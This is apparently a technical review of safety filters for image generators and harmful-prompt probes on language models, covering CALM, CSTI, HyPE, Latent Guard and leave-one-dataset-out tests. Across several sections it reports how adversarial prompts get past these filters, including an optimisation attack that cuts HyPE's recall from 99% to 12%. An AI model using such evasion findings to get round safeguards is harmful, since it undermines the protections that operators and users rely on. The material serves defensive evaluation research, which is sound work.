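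In the toy example, a probe fitted to six of the seven categories would put no weight on the last axis and would miss that category entirely. Park and colleagues tested their classifier on held-out terms but not on held-out categories, so the 94.5% doesn't show whether there is a general unsafe direction or just a sum of directions for the known categories. Fitting the classifier on six categories and testing it on the seventh would have shown which.

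### Evidence from generated images

*Keep It CALM* draws its geometric conclusions from embeddings, but Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested pooled directions on generated images in *When Safety Collides*. They used Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the generator's noise estimate away from a list of keywords. They changed the list and counted the harmful images Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced.

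| Keywords to steer away from | Harmful images, sexual prompts | Harmful images, violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Illegal activity | 64.6% | 18.6% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

For sexual prompts, only the matching keywords worked well, and combining all the categories in one list removed most of the benefit. This is strong evidence against one pooled direction for that generator. But every list had an effect on violent prompts, so violence seems to share something with the other categories, unless the steering just disturbed the pictures. The combined list may also fail because the encoder has to fit all the keywords into a single prompt, so each gets less attention.

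Xiang and colleagues therefore choose the one category that best matches the prompt. With Safe Latent Diffusion, this lowered the share of harmful images on the T2VSafetyBench benchmark from 25.2% to 9.8%. The same idea helped SAFREE much less, reducing the share from 41.5% to 37.5%. When Park and colleagues tested the SAFREE version on Ring-A-Bell, 72.2% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 27.8% for ordinary SAFREE. So pooling categories isn't always the main problem, and picking the wrong single category can be worse.

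Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, ran the most direct test of removing a single direction. They trained an image generator after discarding every image that a safety classifier had flagged, but the generator still produced unsafe images for some adversarial prompts. They then took the difference between the mean embeddings of unsafe and safe prompts and projected it out of the text encoder's output. The share of unsafe images was 15.6% before and 16.8% after, compared with 15.4% when they removed a random direction. Replacing the encoder with Safe-CLIP did reduce unsafe output, from 16.6% to 9.6% in their main evaluation.

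So the encoder affected how unsafe the images were, but not through that direction. The results probably differ from those of Concept Steerers because Friedrich and colleagues tested nine kinds of harm instead of only nudity, used a different encoder (T5-Gemma), and removed a component instead of pushing it past zero.

### Matched pairs instead of one subspace

Park and colleagues use their analysis to motivate their own method, CALM, so they had an incentive to find that global subspaces fail. CALM pairs each of the 210 unsafe terms with a benign counterpart, such as "shooting" with "photography" and "vandalism" with "mural painting". *PurifyGen* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2025) had already added a list of clean concepts to a SAFREE-style projection, but CALM gives each unsafe term its own benign target.

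For each pair, CALM checks whether the prompt's embedding has a higher cosine with the unsafe term or the benign one. It combines the differences into a score for each category and selects up to three categories with positive scores. If there are none, it leaves the prompt alone. For a selected category, it computes the average difference between unsafe and benign terms, scaled to length 1; call it q. A token h that satisfies q·h + 0.05‖h‖ > 0 is on the wrong side of the boundary, and CALM moves it the shortest distance to the right side:

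h′ = h − (q·h + 0.05‖h‖) q.

With several categories, it finds the nearest point that satisfies all the conditions. During the first 30% of the denoising steps, it also compares the generator's noise estimates for the unsafe and benign terms and subtracts the unsafe component from the estimate for the user's prompt.

The text correction still uses linear directions, but it uses one difference of means per category instead of a pooled subspace. The table compares it with SAFREE on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The first three rows give the share of adversarial prompts that produced nudity.

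| | No safeguard | SAFREE | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 79.7% | 27.8% | 7.6% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 80.2% | 28.4% | 17.6% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 96.2% | 60.3% | 18.2% |
| FID on COCO (lower is better) | 24.53 | 26.44 | 24.68 |

Park and colleagues ran SAFREE themselves. Yoon and colleagues report a better result for SAFREE on Ring-A-Bell, 11.4%, though from a different starting rate. On I2P, a vision-language model judged the images for all seven kinds of harm, and CALM reduced the average rate from 37.8% to 15.9%.

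In a smaller test with three samples of 30 prompts, 45.6% of attacks still succeeded after projecting out a pooled subspace, compared with 6.7% with CALM and 10.0% with only CALM's text correction. Letting CALM select all seven categories instead of three gave the same 6.7% success rate, with slightly worse image scores. Choosing a few categories therefore seems to matter less than using matched pairs.

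CALM also worked about as well with a quarter of the pairs, and with new lists from two other language models, even though a category's subspace depends heavily on which terms are in the sample. This is probably because an average over many pairs is much more stable than the directions in which individual terms vary. That stability would help probes that use a difference of means.

Park and colleagues show example images in which CALM preserves harmless scenes of surgery or boxing better than other methods, but they don't report how often it corrects such safety-adjacent prompts. That rate could be compared directly with the 27.0% for their linear classifier.

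## CSTI and HyPE: two alternatives to probing CLIP text embeddings

CSTI and HyPE, two detectors from 2026, identify unsafe prompts using vectors other than CLIP's text embeddings. CSTI applies a linear classifier inside the image generator after the picture has begun to form, and HyPE uses a text encoder that places harmful prompts further from the centre of its embedding space. Both detect many more unsafe prompts than earlier filters built on text encoders. But neither was compared with a linear probe fitted to CLIP embeddings of the same training prompts, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from using different vectors.

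### How CSTI reads the generator

CSTI, short for Conditional Semantic Trajectory Interception, compares the two passes that Stable Diffusion makes at every step, with and without the prompt. Both start from the same noisy picture, so any difference between their internal activations comes from the prompt. CSTI measures this difference at one block of the network:

D_t = H_t(with prompt) − H_t(without prompt),

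where H_t stands for the block's activations at step t. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, Li and colleagues use the middle block of the U-Net. The generator computes both passes anyway, so the subtraction costs almost nothing.

D_t contains a value for every channel (a feature the network computes) at every position in the picture. CSTI reduces each channel to its mean and root mean square (RMS) over all positions. If a channel is +1 in the left half of the picture and −1 in the right half, the mean is 0 but the RMS is 1, so only the RMS shows that the prompt changed something.

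CSTI collects these numbers at steps 5, 10 and 15 out of 50, which gives six per channel. It standardises them, uses PCA to keep the 128 directions in which the training examples vary most, and rescales those directions to equal variance. Logistic regression then produces the risk score. All these operations are linear, so the score is linear in the means and RMS values, but it isn't linear in the activations because the RMS involves squaring them. A version with only the means, which is linear throughout, detected 85.9% of unsafe prompts on average, compared with 94.5% for the full method.

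Li and colleagues fitted a separate detector for each generator and each of two concepts, nudity and violence. They trained each one on 144 plain examples of the concept and 256 benign examples, with no adversarial prompts. PCA matters with so few examples because the middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 1,280 channels and yields 7,680 numbers per prompt, enough for a hyperplane to separate 400 examples under almost any labels. Cover's formula shows that separating 400 randomly labelled examples is practically impossible in the 128 dimensions that PCA keeps.

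### Setting the threshold

In normal use, CSTI sets its threshold using another 200 benign prompts. It stops a prompt if at most 14 of these score at least as high. If new benign prompts come from the same distribution as the 200, the expected false-positive rate is at most (14 + 1)/(200 + 1), or about 7.5%.

The average false-positive rate was 4.2% with all three steps combined, but 15.9% with only step 5, 13.5% with only step 10 and 10.4% with only step 15. Rates that far above 7.5% suggest that the benign test prompts differed from the benign calibration prompts in some way that affected the scores. The same researchers assembled both sets, so prompts from an operator's users would probably differ from the calibration prompts even more.

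### Latent Guard and GuardT2I

Li and colleagues compared CSTI with six other detectors, two of which use the generator's text encoder. One of these, *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024), is a blacklist designed to recognise concepts even when the prompt uses different words for them. The frozen text encoder converts a blacklisted concept, such as "murder", and the user's prompt into token embeddings. A trained cross-attention layer then weights the prompt's tokens by their relevance to the concept. In "a man gets murdered", it should give most weight to "murdered". The weighted tokens yield a vector h_p for the prompt, and a separate linear layer yields a vector h_c for the concept. Latent Guard blocks the prompt if the cosine between h_p and h_c exceeds a threshold for any concept on the list.

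Latent Guard's training data covered 578 concepts. A language model wrote unsafe prompts about each concept and then a safe version of every prompt, such as "a man gets kissed", which gave 32,528 training pairs. A contrastive loss pulls the concept towards its unsafe prompt and pushes it away from the safe version and the other prompts in the batch. Liu and colleagues kept another 145 concepts for testing, because the design lets an operator add a concept to the blacklist without retraining. Latent Guard uses the same encoder, but it is not a linear probe because its attention weights depend on the prompt.

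GuardT2I uses a language model to turn the text embeddings back into ordinary language. This can help with adversarial prompts that look like nonsense to a reader but still steer the generator toward specific content.

The remaining baselines are a standard text classifier and three detectors that work during generation. IGD classifies the predicted noise, Wukong uses early U-Net features, and DAG uses the generator's cross-attention maps.

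### Results at a 5% false-positive rate

The table gives the average share of unsafe prompts detected with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The nudity column averages six prompt collections and the violence column averages two. Most of these collections are adversarial. The last column weights nudity and violence equally.

| Detector | Where it gets its signal | Nudity | Violence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
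| Text classifier | wording of the prompt | 22.1% | 27.8% | 25.0% |
| GuardT2I | text encoder | 58.9% | 21.1% | 40.0% |
| Latent Guard | text encoder | 43.4% | 37.1% | 40.3% |
| DAG | generator | 67.6% | 31.1% | 49.3% |
| Wukong | generator | 83.1% | 85.3% | 84.2% |
| IGD | generator | 94.4% | 87.2% | 90.8% |
| CSTI | generator | 98.2% | 91.5% | 94.9% |

CSTI did about as well with the other four generators. Its overall rate ranged from 92.4% with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to 95.8% with Z-Image, and it had the best score in 37 of 40 combinations of generator and prompt collection. Latent Guard and GuardT2I stayed between 39% and 43%. CSTI's weaker results included 78.4% on MMA-Diffusion with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 83.1% on I2P's violent prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4.

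For this comparison, Li and colleagues set each detector's threshold on the same 300 benign prompts used for testing, allowing at most 15 false positives. All the detectors got the same advantage, so the ranking is fair in that respect, but an operator has to choose the threshold before seeing the prompts. The sample is also small, so 15 false positives among 300 prompts are compatible with a true rate of roughly 3% to 8%. That uncertainty could matter for CSTI's four-point lead over IGD, but it can't explain a 55-point lead over the text-encoder detectors.

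### What the gap shows

The generator's activations depend only on the text embeddings and on random noise unrelated to the prompt, so they can't contain any information about the request that the full table of embeddings lacks. But the generator can convert the information in the embeddings into a form that a linear classifier can use more easily.

A good reason to expect this is that many differently worded prompts lead to similar pictures, so the generator has to bring them to similar internal states at some point. CSTI's nudity detector learned from plain examples and still caught 98.5% of the I2P nudity prompts, which often don't look explicit. Latent Guard caught 20.2% of them and GuardT2I 50.3%.

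The experiment can't confirm this explanation, however, because none of the six baselines is a linear probe on the text embeddings. The detectors differ in several ways besides location:

- CSTI learned from Li and colleagues' own examples, while the baselines followed their released versions where possible.
- CSTI has one detector for nudity and another for violence. Latent Guard has to check a whole list of concepts, and every extra concept is another opportunity for a false alarm, which forces a stricter threshold.
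- CSTI uses logistic regression, while Latent Guard uses trained attention and GuardT2I a language model.

SafeGuider missed only 5.5% of I2P's sexual prompts, which is a reason to doubt that the text encoder is the main obstacle. The figure isn't directly comparable with CSTI's because SafeGuider was tested on easier benign prompts, but it shows that text embeddings allow much better detection than Latent Guard's 20.2%.

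In *InGuard*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on the average of a prompt's token embeddings, using the language models that five newer generators have as text encoders. On 10,000 test prompts, many of them benign but close to a risky category, the network assigned the right severity of sexual content in 93.0% to 93.8% of cases and raised false alarms on 3.8% to 6.6% of benign prompts. The better of two separate text classifiers was right in 90.7% of cases and raised false alarms on 8.0% of benign prompts. These encoders are much larger than CLIP's, and the training and test prompts came from the same procedure, so a linear probe on CLIP might do considerably worse. Still, a text encoder's embeddings can evidently support a good filter when the training data suits the task.

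The best evidence that location matters comes from comparing layers within a generator, because there Li and colleagues kept the training examples and the classifier the same. In SDXL, the detection rate for nudity rose from 73.6% at the earliest layer they examined to 97.6% at the middle block. In Z-Image, the rate for violence rose from 42.4% at layer 0 to 95.5% at layer 14. The processing inside the generator makes unsafe content easier to detect with this method. Some of the information may already be present at the early layers but lost when CSTI averages each channel over the picture.

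Li and colleagues could run the missing comparison with little extra work. They would put CLIP's end-of-text embeddings of the same 400 training prompts through the same PCA and logistic regression, then test the classifier on the same test prompts. A score near 40% would suggest that CSTI leads because of where it reads its features, while a score near 90% would suggest that the training data and the narrow concepts explain most of its lead.

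### Simple and complex classifiers

Much of CSTI's signal is present very early, since at step 5 alone it detected 88.4% of the nudity prompts and 85.2% of the violent ones. Logistic regression also did better on average than a support vector machine, a neural network and a random forest. That supports keeping the classifier simple, although flexible classifiers overfit easily with only 400 examples and might do as well with more.

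In CogVideoX, a video generator, a more complex classifier performed much better. Khatri and Prabhu (2026), in *Latent Space Probing for Adult Content Detection in Video Generative Models*, trained two nonlinear classifiers on the compressed video just before the generator turns it into frames. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are unsafe) and recall (the true-positive rate). A plain convolutional network reached an F1 of 83.9%, and one followed by a transformer reached 97.3%. They didn't test a linear classifier, so these results are little evidence about linear separability.

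The video data have the same flaw as SafeGuider's prompts. Every adult clip came from an adult website and every other clip from YouTube, so differences in lighting, camera work or video compression could have helped the classifiers. The 11,039 clips came from only 160 videos. If the split was even across videos, the test clips came from about 16 of them. Khatri and Prabhu trained on real videos passed through CogVideoX and acknowledge that the classifier's inputs may differ for generated videos.

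### Benign prompts near the boundary

Li and colleagues also measured false positives on OVERT-mini, a set of harmless prompts that closely resemble unsafe ones. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, CSTI flagged 5.3% of 1,600 such prompts, compared with 16.4% for Latent Guard, 32.5% for GuardT2I and 38.4% for the text classifier. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, CSTI flagged 8.25%, slightly more than DAG.

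These rates are much lower than the 27.0% of safety-adjacent terms that CALM's linear classifier flagged, but CALM's classifier had no harmless examples of that kind to learn from. Li and colleagues gave CSTI and the other trainable detectors 200 OVERT prompts before the test. This probably helped a lot, and it supports the idea that a linear classifier can learn to tell a forbidden request from a harmless one on a related subject.

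However, Li and colleagues don't report how many unsafe prompts the adapted detectors still caught. Any detector can reduce its false positives by becoming less sensitive, so the 5.3% would be far less impressive if CSTI's detection rate fell from, say, 95% to 70% after the extra training. They also don't report CSTI's false positive rate on OVERT-mini before the adaptation, which would show how it performs for an operator who hasn't collected such examples.

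### The cost of waiting for the generator

A text filter can refuse a prompt before generation starts, whereas CSTI needs the first 15 steps of generation. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, CSTI takes 0.8 seconds to refuse a prompt, compared with 2.7 seconds for a finished image. With Z-Image, a refusal takes 23 seconds and a finished image takes 62.

The extra computation is modest overall, because harmless prompts have to go through those steps anyway. If CSTI stops 6% of all prompts after 30% of the steps, the wasted computation is about 2% of what generating every image in full would take. InGuard runs a similar check after 44% to 50% of the steps, and its F1 at that point was within two percentage points of that of a classifier run on the finished image.

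CSTI has other practical drawbacks. An operator needs access to the generator's activations and has to fit new detectors for each generator. Some fast generators make only one pass per step, so CSTI has no difference to measure. The score also depends on the random starting noise, so CSTI may stop a borderline prompt on one attempt and accept it on the next.

### Distance in HyPE's hyperbolic space

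HyPE (Hyperbolic Prompt Espial) can detect a harmful prompt before generation starts. *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) builds it on HySAC, a CLIP-like model that represents text and images in hyperbolic space. Volume in this space grows exponentially with distance from the centre, which suits tree-like data. HySAC's developers trained it on pairs of safe and unsafe content so that harmful prompts tend to lie further from the centre.

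Each point has n ordinary coordinates and one extra coordinate, x₀, which the others determine:

x₀² = 1/K + x₁² + … + xₙ².

K is a positive constant that sets how strongly the space curves. The distance between two points is

d(x, y) = (1/√K) arccosh( K (x₀y₀ − x₁y₁ − … − xₙyₙ) ).

HyPE needs only the distance to the centre, where the ordinary coordinates are all zero and x₀ is 1/√K. The formula then reduces to

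d = (1/√K) arccosh(√K x₀).

For example, if K is 1, a vector of ordinary length 1 has x₀ = √2 and lies 0.88 from the centre. A vector of length 10 lies only 3.00 from the centre.

HyPE flags a prompt if this distance exceeds a radius R. The distance depends only on x₀, which depends only on the vector's ordinary length, so HyPE flags every vector longer than a certain length. The boundary is a sphere in the n ordinary coordinates, but in all n + 1 coordinates it is the flat surface where x₀ equals a constant. HyPE is therefore a linear classifier with weights fixed at 1 on x₀ and 0 on everything else, and only its threshold has to be learned.

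This works because of how HySAC was trained. It wouldn't work on CLIP vectors rescaled to length 1. Even without rescaling, the direction of a CLIP embedding affected nudity much more than its length did in SafeText's experiments.

Maljkovic and colleagues chose R using only the benign prompts in ViSU, the dataset of safe and unsafe captions introduced with Safe-CLIP. They minimised

½R² + (1/νn) Σ max(0, dᵢ − R),

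where dᵢ is the distance of training prompt i from the centre, n is now the number of training prompts, and ν is 0.0325. The first term favours a small radius, and the second penalises benign prompts outside it. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the share of training prompts left outside is νR. If R were 1, for instance, 3.25% would lie outside. (The paper describes the effect of ν the other way round, but under this formula a larger ν leaves more benign prompts outside.)

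Only HyPE's radius was learned exclusively from benign prompts. Its encoder, which accounts for nearly all of the detector's performance, had already learned from unsafe examples, although Maljkovic and colleagues present HyPE as a detector trained exclusively on benign prompts.

### HyPE on other datasets

The test data are better designed than SafeGuider's in one important way. Three of the datasets pair each unsafe prompt with a harmless one of similar wording, so a detector can't succeed just by recognising where the prompts came from. For two of them, based on MMA-Diffusion (905 pairs) and SneakyPrompt (182 pairs), Maljkovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write the harmless versions and checked the pairs by hand. Both sets use the original readable prompts, not the adversarial versions.

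The paper reports precision rather than false-positive rates for the paired datasets. But each set has equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, so the false-positive rate is recall × (1 − precision) / precision. The false-positive rates in the table's first three rows come from this formula.

| Test prompts | HyPE: unsafe caught | HyPE: benign flagged | Latent Guard: unsafe caught | Latent Guard: benign flagged |
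|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViSU pairs | 98% | 2% | 52% | 14% |
| MMA-Diffusion pairs | 92% | 2% | 81% | 4% |
| SneakyPrompt pairs | 93% | 44% | 41% | 4% |
| COCO captions | | 1% | | 16% |
| I2P, 340 selected prompts | 66% | | 35% | |
| NSFW56K, captions of explicit images | 99% | | 52% | |

HyPE transfers well to several datasets that were not used to set the radius. But it misses a third of the I2P prompts and flags about 44% of the harmless SneakyPrompt versions. The printed example of these harmless versions describes a woman in red lingerie dancing with a man, whereas the one for MMA-Diffusion describes a woman giving her husband a present. If these examples are typical, HyPE has trouble with harmless prompts that keep some sexual vocabulary, which its 1% false positive rate on COCO does not show.

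Maljkovic and colleagues also tested adversarial prompts. HyPE caught 93% of those based on MMA-Diffusion and 67% of those based on SneakyPrompt. When prompts were optimised with full knowledge of the detector, recall fell from 99% to 12% as the optimisation increasingly favoured evasion over preserving the original meaning. They argue that the prompts had lost most of their harmful intent by then. They support this with example prompts and images, but don't report what share of the prompts that evaded detection still produced unsafe images.

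The baselines' scores vary a lot between the two papers. On adversarial prompts from MMA-Diffusion, Latent Guard caught 80% and GuardT2I 10% in HyPE's evaluation, but both caught 56% in CSTI's evaluation with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The prompts differed because those in HyPE's evaluation targeted HySAC's encoder. So a new detector's large lead over these baselines in one paper is weak evidence of how it would compare with them elsewhere.

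### Is the hyperbolic encoder easier to separate?

To justify using HySAC, Maljkovic and colleagues compared its embeddings with those of CLIP and Safe-CLIP on 23,172 safe and unsafe prompts. They measured the share of each prompt's five nearest neighbours that belonged to the same class as the prompt. The average was 91.3% for HySAC, 77.8% for CLIP and 59.7% for Safe-CLIP.

If the two classes are about the same size, Safe-CLIP's 59.7% is not far above the 50% expected by chance. This fits the prediction, based on Safe-CLIP's training objective, that a filter would work poorly on its embeddings.

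CLIP's 77.8% is based on nearest neighbours, which depend on everything in a prompt, including its subject and setting. In paired data, an unsafe prompt's nearest neighbour may well be its harmless version. A linear probe can ignore what the two versions share and use a single direction in which they differ, so it wouldn't necessarily make mistakes on 22% of prompts.

Maljkovic and colleagues also fitted a sphere to CLIP embeddings of benign ViSU prompts, and it did much worse than HyPE, with an F1 of 0.66 compared with 0.98. (The printed precision of 0.08 must be a mistake, since an F1 of 0.66 with the reported recall of 0.96 requires a precision of about 0.50.) A sphere is a poor choice for CLIP, which wasn't trained to place harmful prompts further from any centre. HySAC was also trained on labelled unsafe examples, while the sphere on CLIP used none. A fairer baseline would be logistic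 regression on CLIP embeddings of both the safe and the unsafe ViSU captions. It would need no new encoder, whereas using HyPE means running HySAC alongside CLIP or replacing the generator's text encoder with HySAC.

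## Probes on language models: the controlled tests of generalisation

A linear probe that separates unsafe prompts from benign ones may have learned what the prompts ask for, or only which dataset each one came from. A good way to check is to leave one dataset at a time out of training and test the probe on it. Nobody seems to have published this test for a linear probe on CLIP text embeddings, but researchers have run it on probes that detect harmful requests from a language model's internal vectors. Those probes did much worse on unseen datasets than on familiar ones, partly because their decision thresholds no longer fitted the scores.

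### The closest tests on CLIP

Latent Guard, the blacklist built on CLIP's text encoder, comes nearest to a controlled test of generalisation. Liu and colleagues tested it on 9,826 prompts about concepts they had left out of training. But they generated the training and test prompts in the same way, so the test covers new concepts but not prompts from a new source. Latent Guard also has the new concept on its blacklist during the test, which is help a linear probe would not get.

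Park and colleagues tested a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings, but only with single words and short phrases from lists made for the same study. SafeGuider and HyPE were tested on prompts from new collections, but SafeGuider's classifier is nonlinear and HyPE uses a different encoder.

### Familiar and unseen datasets

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, fitted probes to seven language models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They used the last layer's vector at the last token of the prompt. Like CLIP's end-of-text embedding, this vector can draw on the whole prompt. The probes were support vector machines, which look for the boundary with the widest gap between the classes.

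Each training set combined harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset with harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. On held-out prompts from the same two sources, the probes were at least 98.8% accurate. Wang and colleagues then tested the probes on two new collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench, and on harmless prompts from Dolly. The table shows results for three of the models.

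| Model | Harmful training prompts | Accuracy, familiar sources | HarmBench flagged | AdvBench flagged | Harmless Dolly prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 7.5% | 15.2% | 5.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 16.5% | 21.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 10.2% |
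| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 30.5% | 43.4% | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 11.0% |

Across the seven models, the probes caught between 0% and 43% of the new harmful requests. One likely reason is that ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist largely of commands. A probe that had learned to flag questions would do very well on data like its training data but miss most of the requests in AdvBench.

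The training sets were also small and narrow. Wang and colleagues took at most 500 prompts from each dataset, so each probe learned from at most 800 examples. Llama-3.1-8B's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, enough for a hyperplane to separate any 800 points in general position, however they are labelled. The high scores on held-out prompts do show that the probes learned a real difference between the two sources, but it could be almost any difference.

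### What each control rules out

Wang and colleagues then ran several controls to find out what the probes had learned. They began with naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words or short sequences of words. Such a classifier gives a prompt the score

s = b + Σ n_w log [ p(w | harmful) / p(w | benign) ],

where n_w is the number of times w occurs in the prompt and the probabilities are its frequencies in the two halves of the training data. This is literally a weighted word list. On familiar sources, accuracy ranged from 84% to 100%, and most combinations of datasets gave more than 95%. So a probe accuracy of 98% on familiar data is not evidence that a language model's vectors contribute much beyond word counts. The probe might still use something better than word counts, but this comparison can't show it.

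In the next control, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each malicious prompt with something harmless but kept the sentence structure. For instance, a request for instructions to make a bomb became one about bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these rewrites, so they do not respond only to harmful content.

The probes scored 8% to 37% on the rewritten prompts. Wang and colleagues describe this as a drop in accuracy of 60 to 90 points, which makes it sound worse than it is. The correct answer changes from "malicious" to "benign" when the content changes, so a probe that ignored the content completely would have scored close to 0%. The higher scores mean that the change affected some decisions. The probes had also seen no harmless prompts of this form in training, and many of the rewrites were probably near-copies of training prompts labelled malicious. GPT-4o was told to choose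 replacements that resembled the original words in sound or form, which can produce odd sentences.

The probes might have flagged the rewrites because of that oddness, or because GPT-4o's edits left some other trace. To check, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the harmless versions to break the original sentence pattern. The share that the probes correctly classified as harmless rose from 24% to 83% in the weakest case, Gemma-3-4B on AdvBench, and from 37% to 100% in the strongest, Qwen2.5-14B on HarmBench. Sentence form therefore seems to explain most of the false alarms. But a language model also wrote Alpaca's instructions, so the rewording may have made the prompts more like the benign training data in other ways.

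Finally, the probes flagged 40% to 80% of the questions in XSTest that are harmless but use alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". The probes may therefore respond to words like "kill" as well as to sentence form, though many of these questions also share their form with harmful ones. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) also tests probes on harmful and harmless requests with matching surface features, and describes the probes in its title as "Risk Detectors, Not Context Adjudicators".

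These controls do not show that the language models fail to represent harmfulness. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether a prompt was safe, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in each dataset. The probes, trained on two narrow collections, had not learned to use that information.

### Shifted thresholds and lost ranking

The 0% to 43% figures are accuracies at a fixed threshold, so a low figure could mean that the probe has lost the ability to rank prompts or that its scores have all shifted.

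Suppose a probe with a threshold of 0 gives normally distributed scores, with a mean of +2 for harmful prompts and −2 for harmless ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for each. The table compares two possible outcomes on a new dataset.

| | Mean score, harmful | Mean score, harmless | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar data | +2 | −2 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 0.998 |
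| All scores fall by 3 | −1 | −5 | 15.9% | under 0.1% | 0.998 |
| Only harmful scores fall by 3 | −1 | −2 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.760 |

The share of harmful prompts caught drops from 97.7% to 15.9% whether all the scores fall or only those of harmful prompts. Moving the threshold to −3 restores the original accuracy if all the scores fall. If only the harmful prompts' scores fall, even the best threshold, −1.5, misclassifies 31% of each class.

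Wang and colleagues don't appear to report AUROCs, but their results on Dolly help to settle the matter. If a probe flags a share f of harmless prompts and a share t of harmful ones, then at least f(1 − t) of all possible pairs are in the wrong order, because the harmless prompt is above the threshold and the harmful one below it. Hence

AUROC ≤ 1 − f(1 − t).

In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a smaller share of HarmBench's harmful prompts than of Dolly's harmless ones. For example, the Gemma-3-27B probe trained with BeaverTailsEval flagged 16.5% of HarmBench and 20.8% of Dolly, so its AUROC on these two datasets can't exceed 0.83. For the other 13 combinations, the upper limit is between 0.83 and 0.95.

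The objection is partly right, because the accuracies exaggerate how much separation the probes had lost, but no new threshold could have restored the near-perfect separation seen on familiar data. These limits come from comparing harmful prompts from one source with harmless prompts from another, as an operator with a single threshold must also do.

Even small changes in wording can worsen a probe's ranking of inputs. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi report that ordinary typos lowered a probe's true-positive rate by 12 points at a 1% false-positive rate, and that recalibration alone could not recover the loss.

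### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the ranking directly, with far more varied training data. The benchmark has 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets and covers harmful requests, attempts to get around a chatbot's rules, and malicious instructions hidden in documents or emails. Fomin merged two similar datasets, leaving 17, then trained a logistic regression on 16 each time and tested it on the one left out. Fomin compared the results with those from ordinary cross-validation, which splits the prompts at random, so every dataset appears in both training and testing.

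| Model | AUROC, random split | AUROC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The AUROC fell by about 8 to 17 points, which is a serious loss, but a probe with an AUROC of 0.91 is still useful. More varied training data seems to help. With the same Llama model, Fomin's probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench when each was left out of training, compared with at most 41.7% and 29.0% for Wang and colleagues. The probes differ in other ways, including their thresholds, so the data may not account for the whole improvement.

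Part of the success on AdvBench probably came from having HarmBench in the training set, and vice versa. When Fomin left out both, which removed the whole category of direct harmful requests, detection in that category dropped from 71.1% to 44.6%. This suggests that a probe can depend heavily on having the relevant kind of harm in its training data. CALM lacks this experiment for its seven categories of unsafe image prompts.

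Fomin's AUROCs aren't completely free of threshold effects, because a different probe scores each left-out dataset and Fomin ranks all the scores together. If one probe gives every prompt in a harmless dataset a slightly high score, those prompts can rank above harmful prompts from another dataset, even if the ranking within each dataset is perfect. But some of the ranking loss occurred within single datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC on the six datasets with both harmful and harmless prompts ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

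Choosing a cut-off for the probe's output probability was also a problem, because the best value ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.01 for all datasets raised F1 from 0.793 to 0.848. An operator would need labelled prompts from the new source to find such a cut-off, and the best value for one source can work poorly for another.

### How probes recognise the source

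Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only harmful prompts or only harmless ones, so any feature that identifies one of these datasets also predicts the label. Enron, for example, is a collection of business emails, all of which Fomin labelled harmless, so a probe could score well on it by recognising email formatting.

Fomin tested how easy this shortcut would be by training a classifier to guess which dataset a prompt came from. The classifier was right 89.1% of the time using Llama's ordinary vectors and 96.6% of the time using sparse autoencoder features, compared with about 6% by chance, so both clearly contain the information needed for the shortcut.

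Showing that a probe uses it is harder. With sparse autoencoder features, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full probe, w_j, with its weight when dataset i was missing from training:

r_j = minimum over i of w_j(without i) / w_j.

If a feature's weight falls from 2 to 0.2 when one dataset is missing, r_j is at most 0.1, so the feature mattered mainly because of that dataset. Fomin counted features with r_j below 0.5 as shortcuts. They made up 28% of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama and 44% on Gemma. Removing all of these shortcuts changed the average AUROC on Llama by only 0.1 points because other features compensated, so Fomin doesn't claim that these particular shortcuts cause the gap.

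Deleting the information about the source didn't help either. When Fomin removed the 16 directions that best distinguished the datasets, accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. About 9% of the probe's squared weight lay in the space spanned by the 16 dataset-distinguishing directions, compared with 0.4% expected by chance, so some directions evidently carry information about both the source and the harm. None of the seven remedies Fomin tried, including reweighting the datasets and training against a dataset classifier, improved accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

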